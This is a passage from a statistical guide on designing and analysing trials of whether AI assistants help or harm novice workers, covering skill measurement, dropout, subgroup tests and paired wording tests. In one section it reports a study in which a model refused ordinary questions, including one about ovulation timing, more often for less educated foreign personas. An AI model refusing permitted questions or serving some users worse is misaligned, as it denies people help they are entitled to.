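The two groups should otherwise have similar working conditions. In their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar, which contained solutions the participants had already seen. Both groups lost their sidebar before the final test, so the surprise of losing it couldn't explain the difference in scores.

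### 2. Measure skill before anyone gets the AI

Liu and colleagues' first experiment shows the danger of judging skill by work done with the AI. They excluded people based mainly on scores during the task, which removed 43 of 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of 191 in the AI group (3%). When they instead screened people with a test beforehand, they excluded 13% of the control group and 12% of the AI group. The apparent harm from AI fell from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, although a new sidebar and other changes may explain part of the drop.

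The skill test should be separate from the outcome measure. Otherwise, participants who score low on a bad day and later return to their usual performance could appear to have been helped by the AI.

A very short skill test will put many people in the wrong group. Suppose novices lose 8 points with an AI and skilled users gain 10. If a fifth of the people labelled novices are actually skilled, the average effect on the "novices" will be 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 10 = −4.4 points, just over half the true loss. Shen and Tamkin used a warm-up exercise of about four minutes, which is enough for a rough statistical adjustment but not for reliably identifying novices.

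Skill with AI needs its own measure. It was the kind of skill that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees mostly talked about, and they suggested four ways of dealing with differences in it:

- selecting participants by their proficiency
- randomising separately within levels of experience
- giving everyone introductory training
- adjusting for AI skill in the analysis

A trial can hide harm to novices if it excludes people who are bad at using AI or trains every participant, because it then can't show what happens to unskilled or untrained users. Randomising within skill levels keeps these users in the trial and lets researchers compare them with similar people who don't have the AI.

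### 3. Recruit enough novices and randomise within skill levels

The median trial in the interviews had 110 participants. If a third were novices and half of those had AI, the estimated effect on novices would come from comparing about 18 people with 18 others. Some trials have far fewer novices. Only four of the 52 developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had been coding for three years or less.

Researchers can make novices a larger share of the trial than they are of the workforce. If novices are a fifth of a company's staff, they could be half of the trial, and the researchers could weight each group by its share of the staff when calculating the company-wide average.

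They should then randomise novices and skilled users separately. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, ten novices have about a one-in-three chance of splitting 7–3 or worse. A small group can even end up entirely with or entirely without the treatment, leaving nothing to compare (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). For trials with fewer than 500 people, the guidelines recommend randomising in small blocks within each skill level, so that, for example, two of every four novices get the AI. According to *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), blocking makes estimates more precise but doesn't remove any bias, so it can't make up for a poor skill test or uneven dropout.

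Close observation can suggest how an AI harms novices, but it can't show whether they would have done better without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that trials of AI assistance should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour rather than aim for large samples, partly because the results don't currently feed into yes-or-no decisions. But a company deciding whether to give its recruits an AI does face such a decision.

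### 4. Write down what would count as harm

Researchers should choose their subgroups before seeing any results, as Otis and colleagues did in Kenya. They should register the test that defines a novice, the cutoff score, the main outcome and the smallest loss that would matter. These entries should be as specific as a cutoff of 50% on the skill test and a loss of three correct answers in every hundred, rather than a general plan to "explore differences by experience".

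Autor's registration of the patent-lawyer trial meets part of this standard. It names junior and expert lawyers and lists five grading criteria, but the public version leaves the smallest detectable effect blank and sets no threshold for harm. A threshold would have let readers judge whether the uncertain result for juniors was reassuring.

The guidelines set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. This sensibly guards against announcing benefits that aren't real, but it makes real harm easier to dismiss. The loss among low performers in Kenya, with a corrected p-value of 0.02, would not meet the threshold. A company could reasonably require strong evidence before advertising a benefit and weaker evidence before pausing a rollout to novices.

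### 5. Choose outcomes that can show a hidden loss

Graders should score correctness separately from presentation, so that fluent writing can't conceal a wrong answer. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues also gave no writing marks to very short replies with no correct content. Graders should not know who had access to AI, and should see the work in random order.

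Some losses appear later or fall on someone else. A novice's report may look finished because a senior colleague spent an hour repairing it. Autor planned to count how many rounds of review real patent drafts needed, which could reveal such hidden repair work. In customer support, repeat contacts and refunds can reveal similar losses.

To find out whether people have learned less, researchers need to test them without AI, after a delay and on new material. In the Argentine study, less educated people who had been given AI scored 0.17 SD higher on the follow-up questions than those who hadn't. But they answered immediately after the task and about the same business problem, so they may have remembered the case without becoming better at solving others. It's also worth recording how often people give up, as Liu and colleagues did by counting skipped problems.

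Measuring confidence is useful only if researchers compare participants' confidence with their scores. Participants can estimate how many of their answers are right before they see any grades. A novice who gets six out of ten but guesses nine probably doesn't know when to ask for help, unlike one who guesses six.

With this many measures, one is likely to look bad by chance. The guidelines recommend choosing a single main outcome in advance. They also recommend listing possible harms, such as lost skill and over-reliance, measuring them the same way in both groups, and reporting all of them.

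A pilot with novices can show whether these measures work. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, only 60% of developers without AI finished on time, compared with 90% of those with it. Some were struggling with basic Python syntax, which the trial wasn't meant to test, so the researchers added hints. Without a pilot, an irrelevant obstacle like this could make AI seem especially helpful to novices.

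### 6. Protect the comparison while the trial runs

People in the control group can often open a chatbot on their phones. In their first pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the control group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. They solved the problem by switching to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

Cruces and colleagues saved a copy of each person's answer every minute and recorded when anyone left the page. They found direct signs of AI use, such as pasted fragments of a chatbot conversation, in 6% of the control group. Another 7% had left the page and then added text in suspiciously large chunks. By this estimate, 11% of the less educated people in the group and 15% of the more educated used AI. These checks could have missed someone who used a phone.

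When people in the control group use an AI anyway, both harm and benefit look smaller, as they do when few people in the AI group use it. Suppose using an AI lowers novices' scores by 10 points. If 90% of the AI group and 25% of the control group use it, the measured drop is 10 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 6.5 points. If skilled users in the control group use an AI more than novices there do, the AI may also seem to affect skilled users and novices differently when it doesn't.

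Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested keeping the control group from using AI by blocking AI websites, lending people restricted laptops and separating the groups. They also suggested an "amnesty" in which participants can admit to using AI without penalty, so that researchers can check whether the result changes when they leave those people out. Paying for good results makes a trial more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Even people who agree to a ban may break it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers asked people to stop using AI assistants and monitored their ChatGPT use through a browser extension. Of those in the treatment group who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

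The AI can change during a trial. One interviewee, who was running a cybersecurity study, noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had started refusing more requests. Researchers should use a fixed version where they can and record every change. If an update is unavoidable, all participants using the AI should get it on the same day, though the trial will then measure the effect of a changing product. Researchers should also enrol novices and skilled users at the same time, because if most novices join after an update, a difference between versions could be mistaken for an effect of skill.

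People may also refuse to work without AI, as many developers did in METR's second trial. Assigning tasks centrally prevents participants from holding back those they would rather do with AI, and promising the control group access later gives its members a reason to stay. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often introduce tools in stages anyway. If a company randomizes the order in which people get the tool, those still waiting can serve as the control group.

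### 7. Keep track of people who leave

Dropout can make a harmful AI system seem helpful. Consider a hypothetical trial with 100 novices who use AI and 100 who don't. In each group, 70 are steady workers who score 50 with or without AI. The other 30 are struggling and score 30 without AI but only 10 with it. The control group averages 44 and the AI group 38, a loss of 6 points. But if 20 of the struggling novices with AI quit before the final test, the remaining 80 average 45, and the AI seems to have helped.

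| How researchers treat the 20 who quit | Estimated effect on novices |
|---|---|
| Obtain their results anyway | −6 |
| Leave them out | +1 |
| Assume AI made no difference to them | −2 |
| Calculate Lee bounds | −2.5 to +2.5 |

The last two are common repairs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used both after 32 people quit a conversation in which an AI challenged a conspiracy theory. Only 3 quit an unrelated conversation, and nobody quit the group that received a list of information. The researchers first assumed that the people who left hadn't changed their minds. This assumption is cautious in a test of whether an AI works, but not in a test of whether it does harm.

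Lee bounds trim the group that lost fewer people until both groups have the same completion rate. In the example, researchers would calculate the effect twice, once without the 20 lowest scorers in the control group and once without the 20 highest, and report both results. The method assumes that the AI may make people quit but never persuades anyone to stay. The bounds cover only people who would have stayed whichever group they were in. They leave out the novices who quit because of the AI, who may be the ones it harmed most. In this example, the bounds do not include the true loss of 6 points.

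Uneven dropout between trial groups isn't rare. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a workplace experiment, 55% of people following a demanding routine for working with AI submitted no document in the final exercise, compared with 37% of the control group. In *The GPT Surprise* (2024), offering GPT-4 to students in a large online coding course cut participation in an optional exam by 4.3 percentage points. Students who adopted GPT-4 did better in the exam, but the scores can't show how it affected students who skipped the exam.

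The direction of the error depends on who leaves. If struggling people left the control group, the remaining group would be more skilled, so the AI's benefit would look smaller. One example in the guidelines incorrectly states that it would look larger.

Researchers should compare dropout between people with and without AI at each skill level. Cruces and colleagues made this comparison after 35% of eligible people did not finish. Completion rates with and without AI differed by 0.3 percentage points among less educated people and 3.7 points among more educated people, and neither difference was statistically significant. The best protection against dropout is an outcome that doesn't depend on people's cooperation, such as exam marks or company records.

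### A design for a fictional support tool

Alder, an invented broadband company, wants to give its support agents an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers. It plans an eight-week trial.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Agents without the assistant keep the usual chat window, help pages and access to colleagues. |
| Baseline skill | Everyone solves 20 practice cases without AI, under supervision. Novices are agents who solve fewer than 12. Alder separately records time in the job and practice with AI. |
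| Sample | Alder recruits 400 novices and 400 skilled agents, and randomly gives half of each group the assistant. |
| Main outcome | Senior agents check 20 randomly chosen chats per agent for correct answers, without knowing who had AI. |
| Harm that counts | The share of correct answers is at least 3 percentage points lower among novices with AI than among novices without it. The same limit applies to skilled agents. |
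| Other outcomes | Alder tracks clarity, repeat contacts, refunds, time colleagues spend fixing mistakes, and agents' estimates of their own accuracy. |
| Unaided performance | Alder switches the assistant off for a week, then gives everyone 20 new practice cases. |
| Other AI tools | Work computers block public chatbots, and a final survey offers an amnesty. |
| Model changes | The version stays fixed. Any urgent update reaches all users on the same day. |
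| Refusals | Software assigns the chats, and the control group gets the assistant after the final test if the trial finds no harm. |
| Dropout | Agents who stop using the assistant stay in the analysis. Alder interviews anyone who leaves, and reviews the trial if novices with AI leave noticeably more often than novices without it. |

If agents' scores on the checked chats have an SD of about 10 points, the trial would detect a 3-point loss among novices about 85% of the time. The main cost is checking 16,000 chats, which would take about 800 hours at three minutes each. Alder could save money by checking fewer chats from skilled agents, but it might miss the kind of harm seen among top performers in the Alibaba trial.

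## Analysing results by skill level

When Alder's trial ends, its analysts could use a regression to estimate how the assistant's effect changes with skill, based on each agent's exact score on the 20 practice cases. They could also compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't, separately for novices and skilled agents, but this would group an agent who solved 11 cases with one who solved 3 rather than with one who solved 12.

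### An effect that varies with skill

The standard model is the one that could have tested whether weaker consultants lost more on the brand task:

Y = a + bT + cS + d(T × S) + error

Y is the outcome, here the percentage of an agent's checked chats that had correct answers. T is 1 for agents with access to the assistant and 0 for the rest. S is baseline skill, and the error covers everything else that makes agents' results differ.

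An agent with skill s would average a + cs without access and a + b + cs + ds with it. The difference, b + ds, is the effect of access at that skill. The effect improves as skill rises if d is positive and worsens if d is negative. It changes sign at s = −b/d.

Suppose Alder estimates that b is −8 and d is 0.8. The effect is then −8 + 0.8 × the number of practice cases solved, so it is zero at 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 cases. For the intervals below, suppose also that the 800 agents solved 12.5 cases on average, with an SD of 4, and that results have an SD of 10 points among agents with the same skill and access.

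| Practice cases solved | Effect of access, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | −6.9 to −1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.6 to +1.6 |
| 12.5 (the average) | +2 | +0.6 to +3.4 |
| 15 | +4 | +2.4 to +5.6 |
| 20 | +8 | +5.1 to +10.9 |

Alder's definition of harm would probably miss this problem. If the agents it counts as novices solved 9 cases on average, their mean loss is 0.8 points, which is below the 3-point limit, even though agents who solved 5 cases lose about 4 points.

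The estimate for the weakest agents depends heavily on assuming that the effect changes with skill in a straight line. Only about 30 of the 800 agents would have solved 5 cases or fewer, so the estimate of −4 comes mostly from the pattern among stronger agents. If the assistant harms only people below some skill threshold, a straight line could badly understate their loss. Analysts can check this by estimating the effect separately in several skill bands.

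The crossing point is uncertain too, because it is one estimate divided by another. In this example its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 12 cases. The formula also gives a crossing point whenever d isn't exactly zero, even if nobody has that level of skill. In Noy and Zhang's writing trial, the gain would have reached zero only near the top of the grading scale.

Here b is the effect on an agent who solved no practice cases, but it is easy to misread as the average effect. If Alder subtracts 12.5 from every skill score before running the regression, b becomes +2, the effect at average skill, and d stays the same. A reader's comment on *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, describes this mistake in a published study. The results showed that strong safety leadership helped small hospitals learn from errors and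 had roughly no effect in large ones. The researchers took the small-hospital figure for a general effect and concluded that leadership helps everywhere but helps small hospitals more.

### Significant for experts, not significant for novices

Many researchers test the effect on each group separately, then compare whether the results are statistically significant. Gelman explains what is wrong with this in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005). His example uses standard errors, which measure the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

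His figures could describe an AI trial in which experts gain 25 points and novices gain 10, each with a standard error of 10. The experts' gain is statistically significant (p = 0.012) and the novices' gain is not (p = 0.32). But the difference between the two gains is 15 points, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

The trial therefore doesn't establish that experts gained more or that novices gained nothing. The interval for novices runs from about −10 to +30 points, so they may have gained more than the experts did or lost 10 points.

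Cancer researchers have long made the same mistake, according to *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* (1994). It recommends testing the difference directly and giving a confidence interval for the effect in each group. In the model above, the direct test is whether d is zero. Wu and colleagues needed such a test to show that AI had widened the gap between weak and strong puzzle solvers.

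When the outcome is either success or failure, the result of even a direct test can depend on how researchers express the effect, as *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* (2005) discusses. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 20% to 30% and experts' from 60% to 70%. Both groups gain 10 percentage points. In relative terms, novices' successes rise by 50% and experts' by 17%, which looks like levelling, but novices' failures fall by 12.5% and experts' by 25%, which looks like amplification. Harm is less ambiguous because a lower success rate is worse on all of these measures.

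### How many people a trial needs

Testing whether two effects differ usually takes far more people than testing the average effect. Suppose a trial has N people, half of them novices and half experts, and half of each group gets the AI. Call the standard deviation of results within each group σ. The average effect compares two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

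The difference between the effects on novices and experts involves four groups of N/4, so its standard error is twice as large:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero, made up of 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time. With results in SD units, σ is 1, and the required numbers are:

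- An average effect of 0.2 SD: (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.2)² = 784 people.
- A difference of 0.2 SD between the two halves: (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.2)² = 3,136 people.
- A difference of 0.1 SD between the two halves: (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.1)² = 12,544 people.

The last figure is 16 times the first, the ratio in Gelman's title. He assumes that the difference between groups is half as large as the average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a multiple of about four, which is right if the difference is as large as the average effect. The guidelines' strict significance threshold of 0.005 would increase all three numbers by about 70%, taking the last to roughly 21,300.

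A large crossover is easier to detect than modest levelling or amplification. The average effect is 0.2 SD in every row of this table.

| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.15 SD | +0.25 SD | 0.10 SD | 12,544 |
| +0.10 SD | +0.30 SD | 0.20 SD | 3,136 |
| 0 | +0.40 SD | 0.40 SD | 784 |
| −0.10 SD | +0.50 SD | 0.60 SD | 349 |

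But a trial can detect a difference between experts and novices without showing that novices lost. With the effects in the last row, a trial of 349 people would probably find that experts fared better than novices, but would have only about a 10% chance of finding a statistically significant loss among novices. Detecting that loss with 80% power would require 3,136 novices, or 6,272 people if half were experts.

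Small trials also overestimate the differences they find. A trial with 784 people has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. Gelman calculates that when such a trial gets a significant result, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant.

A good baseline test reduces the number of people a trial needs. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with the final results, the cS term in the regression accounts for about half of the variation, so the trial needs about half as many people. If a poor baseline test puts a fifth of each group in the wrong half, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people.

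### Testing for a crossover

A significant d means the effect changes with skill, but not necessarily that it changes sign. To check for a sign change, statisticians most often use a test that Gail and Simon published in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that there is no crossover, meaning the AI either harms no group or helps no group. Hudson and Shojaie (2020) explain the two-group case in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*. The estimated effects must have opposite signs, and the p-value is half the larger of their ordinary p-values. A crossover is therefore significant at the 5% level only if both estimates are at least 1.64 standard errors from zero.

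The draft figures from Kenya give a rough illustration. The low performers' loss was about 2.9 standard errors from zero and the high performers' gain about 1.8. The evidence for the gain is weaker, so it determines the p-value for a crossover, which is between 0.03 and 0.04. With the published corrected p-value of 0.09 for high performers, the crossover p-value would be 0.045. This is moderate evidence of a crossover.

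A company worried about novices should measure the AI's effect on them directly rather than rely on this test. If the AI makes novices perform worse and doesn't help experts, there is no crossover, but the AI has still harmed novices.

It is also very hard to show that AI helps experts and does nothing for novices. Hudson and Shojaie point out that no amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero. They suggest testing whether one effect is many times larger than the other. A company may find it more useful to show that any loss among novices is smaller than a limit it set in advance.

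With many groups, the Gail–Simon test can miss obvious crossovers. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) simulated 100 groups, of which a treatment helped 20 and harmed 80 by the same amount. The Gail–Simon test found the crossover 3% of the time, while the paper's own method found it about half the time. That method sets aside groups whose results clearly point in the opposite direction to the effect being tested, then adjusts the remaining p-values to keep the test valid.

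Zhao and colleagues also tested data on schools that had replaced the long summer holiday with shorter, more frequent breaks. The Gail–Simon test for a crossover gave a p-value of 0.011 between 55 schools but 0.351 between their 11 districts. The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of groups. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of 0.088 on the data they analysed in 1985, while a newer test gives 0.040. The test therefore belongs in the registered plan alongside the groups.

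### Correcting for many subgroups

A company that tests ten independent subgroups at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the AI affects nobody. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.005.

Other corrections are less strict. Suppose a trial tests five subgroups and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30.

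- Bonferroni compares each with 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, so one result counts.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two results count.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank × 0.05 ÷ 5, and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Four results count.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false alarm. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among statistically significant results, so it allows more false alarms but misses less real harm. It is a reasonable choice for deciding which groups to investigate further, but Holm is better for a final claim that a particular group was harmed.

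Corrections matter for findings of harm as well as findings of benefit. Zhao and colleagues analysed 48 studies of teaching methods that had students write more. The average effect was positive, but one study found a significant loss. None of Zhao and colleagues' tests for a crossover came close to significance, so that loss could well have been due to chance.

Trying several cutoffs and reporting one creates the same problem, but readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. TFD, who reanalysed METR's data on developers, openly describes this kind of search. TFD first used the number of minutes that developers expected AI to save, got odd results, and then switched to a one-hour cutoff, partly because it produced larger differences. The resulting estimates also have no measure of uncertainty, so they are a reason to test the question in a new trial, not evidence that the effects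 differ.

### Searching for harmed groups with machine learning

Sometimes researchers don't know in advance who is at risk. An assistant might harm only new agents who work nights and handle billing questions, a combination that few people would think to test. Machine-learning methods can search many such combinations.

Causal forests are one of the best-known methods. The program draws many random subsamples of participants and builds a "tree" from each, repeatedly splitting people by characteristics such as skill, age or shift to separate those with larger effects from those with smaller ones. To predict the effect on a particular user, the program takes the people who often end up in the same branch as that user and compares those who had the AI with those who didn't. Most versions choose the splits with one part of the data and estimate the effects with another, since reusing the same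 people would make chance differences look real.

A model's predictions of an effect always vary from person to person, even when the effect doesn't. In *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, Athey and Wager (2019) used a causal forest on simulated data for 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, modelled on a real trial of whether teaching pupils that intelligence can grow improves their marks. The predicted effects differed visibly between pupils. Athey and Wager then compared the actual effect on pupils with high and low predictions, and tested whether the predictions tracked the real effects. Neither test found a significant difference.

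In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), Chen, Aebersold and colleagues tried 17 methods on two stroke trials with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. None reliably predicted who would benefit among patients whose data it had not used. The true effects may have varied little between patients, but a company with a few hundred employees should still expect little from using these methods to find out whom an AI system helps. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that they can also miss real differences when a trial has few people and many recorded characteristics.

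A safer approach is to use the predictions only to form groups. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes a method in which researchers train a model on one part of the data, group the remaining people by predicted effect, and measure the average effect in each group. In one of its illustrations, a forest's raw predictions differ widely between people even though the true effect is zero for everyone.

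If the group predicted to do worst with the AI does in fact do worse with it than without it, that is good evidence that the AI harms that group. It doesn't show which characteristic caused the harm, or that every member was harmed. If researchers already suspect that novices are at risk, a planned test of skill alone is more likely to find the harm than a search through twenty characteristics.

### Recovery, ceilings and narrower spreads

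The tendency of low scorers to recover on a second test, called regression to the mean, complicated the results for Alibaba's agents and the Boston consultants. The regression model shows how misleading it can be. If the two tests use the same scale, the average improvement among people with the AI is:

Y − S = a + b + (c + d − 1) × S

Suppose that without AI, each extra point on the first test predicts only half a point more on the second, so c is 0.5. If the AI helps everyone equally, d is zero, and each extra point on the first test predicts half a point less improvement, which looks like levelling. Even if the AI helps experts more, with d at +0.2, each extra point predicts 0.3 points less improvement, so the result still looks like levelling. Researchers can avoid this error, as in Kenya, by comparing weak performers given AI only with equally weak performers in the control group.

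A score ceiling can also make AI appear to narrow the gap between novices and experts when it doesn't. If AI improved everyone's performance by the equivalent of 10 points on a test marked out of 100, novices who averaged 50 would rise to 60, but experts already scoring 95 could gain only 5. A test with some harder questions would show that both groups had improved equally.

A test that is too hard can hide harm to novices, because those who would score zero without the AI can't score any lower with it, however bad its advice. If most novices score zero on a test, a trial that finds no harm is not reassuring. Researchers can check whether a test is too hard or too easy by running a pilot and counting how many people get the lowest and highest possible scores.

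Researchers may also notice that scores vary less among people with the AI and conclude that the weakest people improved. In this invented trial, half of the people are novices and half are experts. Each cell gives two equally common scores.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' scores | 30 and 60 (average 45) | 40 and 44 (average 42) |
| Experts' scores | 50 and 80 (average 65) | 66 and 70 (average 68) |
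| Average for everyone | 55 | 55 |
| SD for everyone | 18.0 | 13.2 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 40 |

With the AI, the overall spread of scores narrows and the lowest score rises by 10 points, but novices do worse on average. The AI makes scores more consistent within each group, which hides the widening gap between the groups. Evaluators can see the novices' loss only if they sort people by baseline skill.

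### How many people the AI harmed

Even a perfect analysis by skill level gives only the average effect at each level. A manager may want to know what share of users the AI harmed, but a trial generally can't show that because it never measures the AI's effect on any one person.

Suppose 60% of people succeed at a task without AI and 70% succeed with it. The AI may have turned failure into success for 10% of people and harmed nobody. Or it may have helped 40% and harmed 30%. Both produce the same trial results. The share harmed can't exceed 30%, because a harmed person is someone who fails with the AI but would have succeeded without it, and only 30% fail with it. In general:

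- The lowest possible share is the success rate without AI minus the success rate with it, or zero if that is negative.
- The highest possible share is the success rate without AI or the failure rate with it, whichever is smaller.

A larger trial would measure the 60% and 70% more precisely, but the share harmed could still be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how to narrow this range using participants' information from before the trial, such as their baseline skill. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits the simpler limits to Gadbury and colleagues (2004).

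Suppose the same trial had equal numbers of novices and experts, and that novices' success rate fell from 50% to 45% while experts' rose from 70% to 95%.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 45% | 5% to 50% |
| Experts | 70% | 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Everyone, using skill | 60% | 70% | 2.5% to 27.5% |
| Everyone, ignoring skill | 60% | 70% | 0% to 30% |

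The overall range has barely shrunk, but it no longer includes zero. If the trial measured these rates accurately, the AI harmed at least one novice in twenty. In a real trial the rates are estimates, so the limits of the range need confidence intervals too.

Kallus also proves that a trial can determine the share exactly only when everyone with the same characteristics would get the same result in one of the two conditions. If no complete beginner can build a working app without AI, for example, an AI coding agent can't turn a beginner's success into a failure. It could still harm beginners in ways this measure leaves out, such as helping them release an app that leaks its users' passwords.

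## Checks that do not need a trial: benchmarks, simulated users and usage records

Alder's trial would be too slow and costly to repeat for every new version of its assistant, but the company could run cheaper checks much more often. These checks can reveal faults that are likely to hurt novices, though they don't compare novices who have the AI with similar novices who don't.

### What a benchmark leaves out

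A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for a model. The model's score is the same no matter who later uses the model, so it can't show a difference between novices and experts. The score also doesn't measure how people describe their problem or whether they believe the reply.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 people recruited online answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved.

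GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when tested alone, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. Across individual questions, a model's accuracy when tested alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation would have been about 0.9 if the two had measured the same thing. The model's accuracy correlated even less, at about 0.26, with how much people improved on their unaided answers.

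Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but people using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Most people had not typed in the original question, and many had asked a slightly different one, such as a maths problem with a vital detail missing. Novices may make this mistake more often, because experts are more likely to know which details are vital, but the study doesn't compare people by skill. The two models in the study are old, and a newer one might ask for the missing detail.

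### Answers to less educated users

A model might also give novices worse answers to the same question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by placing a short biography of the supposed user before each of 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

In one comparison, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

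| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the highly educated one, but the same gap for the Americans was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, and fell further for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so the presence of any biography, rather than low education, seems to have caused the drop.

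Claude lost some of these marks by refusing to answer. Across both question sets and several biographies, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it refused to tell one villager when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but it answered other users correctly.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies in their study may be caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations could pick up similar details. The biographies described education, nationality and fluency in English, which are at best proxies for skill at a task. All three models are out of date, so the figures don't show how current models behave.

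Newer evidence addresses a related question, whether a model's answers depend on how fluently the user writes. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had an AI translate real users' writing requests from Chinese into better or worse English. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models with downloadable weights, and another AI rated the replies out of five. They also scored aspects of each request's English, such as organisation and vocabulary, from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect raised the reply's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points.

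Going from the worst English to the best on one aspect therefore added about 0.1 to 0.4 points. This is small, but someone who writes poor English is usually weak on several aspects at once. The AI's ratings correlated only 0.55 with human ratings, and some translations may have lost some meaning as well as fluency.

### Building a paired test

A company can make the same kind of comparison with its own assistant by asking it about the same problem in an expert's words and in a novice's. Suppose an Alder customer wants to switch from a copper phone line to one that runs over broadband. They wear an alarm pendant that calls for help through the phone line. Some of these alarms don't work on the new lines, and a new line stops working in a power cut unless it has a backup battery. An agent asks the assistant whether to book the switch.

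| | No assumption | False assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's words | "Customer migrating from copper to digital voice, has a telecare pendant. OK to book?" | "Customer migrating from copper to digital voice. Telecare pendant will carry over as is. OK to book?" |
| Novice's words | "Customer's getting the new phone line and has one of those alarm necklaces. Can I book it?" | "Customer's getting the new phone line. Their alarm necklace will just plug in like before. Can I book it?" |

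All four versions mention the switch and the alarm. If only the novice's version contained the false assumption, Alder couldn't tell whether the wording or the assumption caused a bad answer.

Senior agents then mark each reply on three points, without seeing which version produced it:

- **Correctness:** the reply tells the agent to wait until the alarm's supplier confirms that it works on the new line.
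- **Warning:** the reply mentions power cuts and the backup battery.
- **False premise:** where the question assumes that the alarm will work, the reply corrects this.

If the assistant tells the expert to wait but tells the novice to go ahead, that could be chance, because models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Alder therefore writes 100 problems like this one. These are invented results for correctness, using the versions with no false assumption:

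| | Novice's version right | Novice's version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's version right | 82 | 10 |
| Expert's version wrong | 2 | 6 |

The assistant is right 92% of the time for experts and 84% for novices. Only the 12 problems with different results are evidence about wording. The assistant was right only for experts on 10 of them and only for novices on 2. If wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the assistant serves novices worse. Alder can repeat the test whenever the model changes.

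It should also try a version that never mentions the alarm, because a novice may not realise it matters. A good reply would then ask whether the customer has any equipment that uses the phone line.

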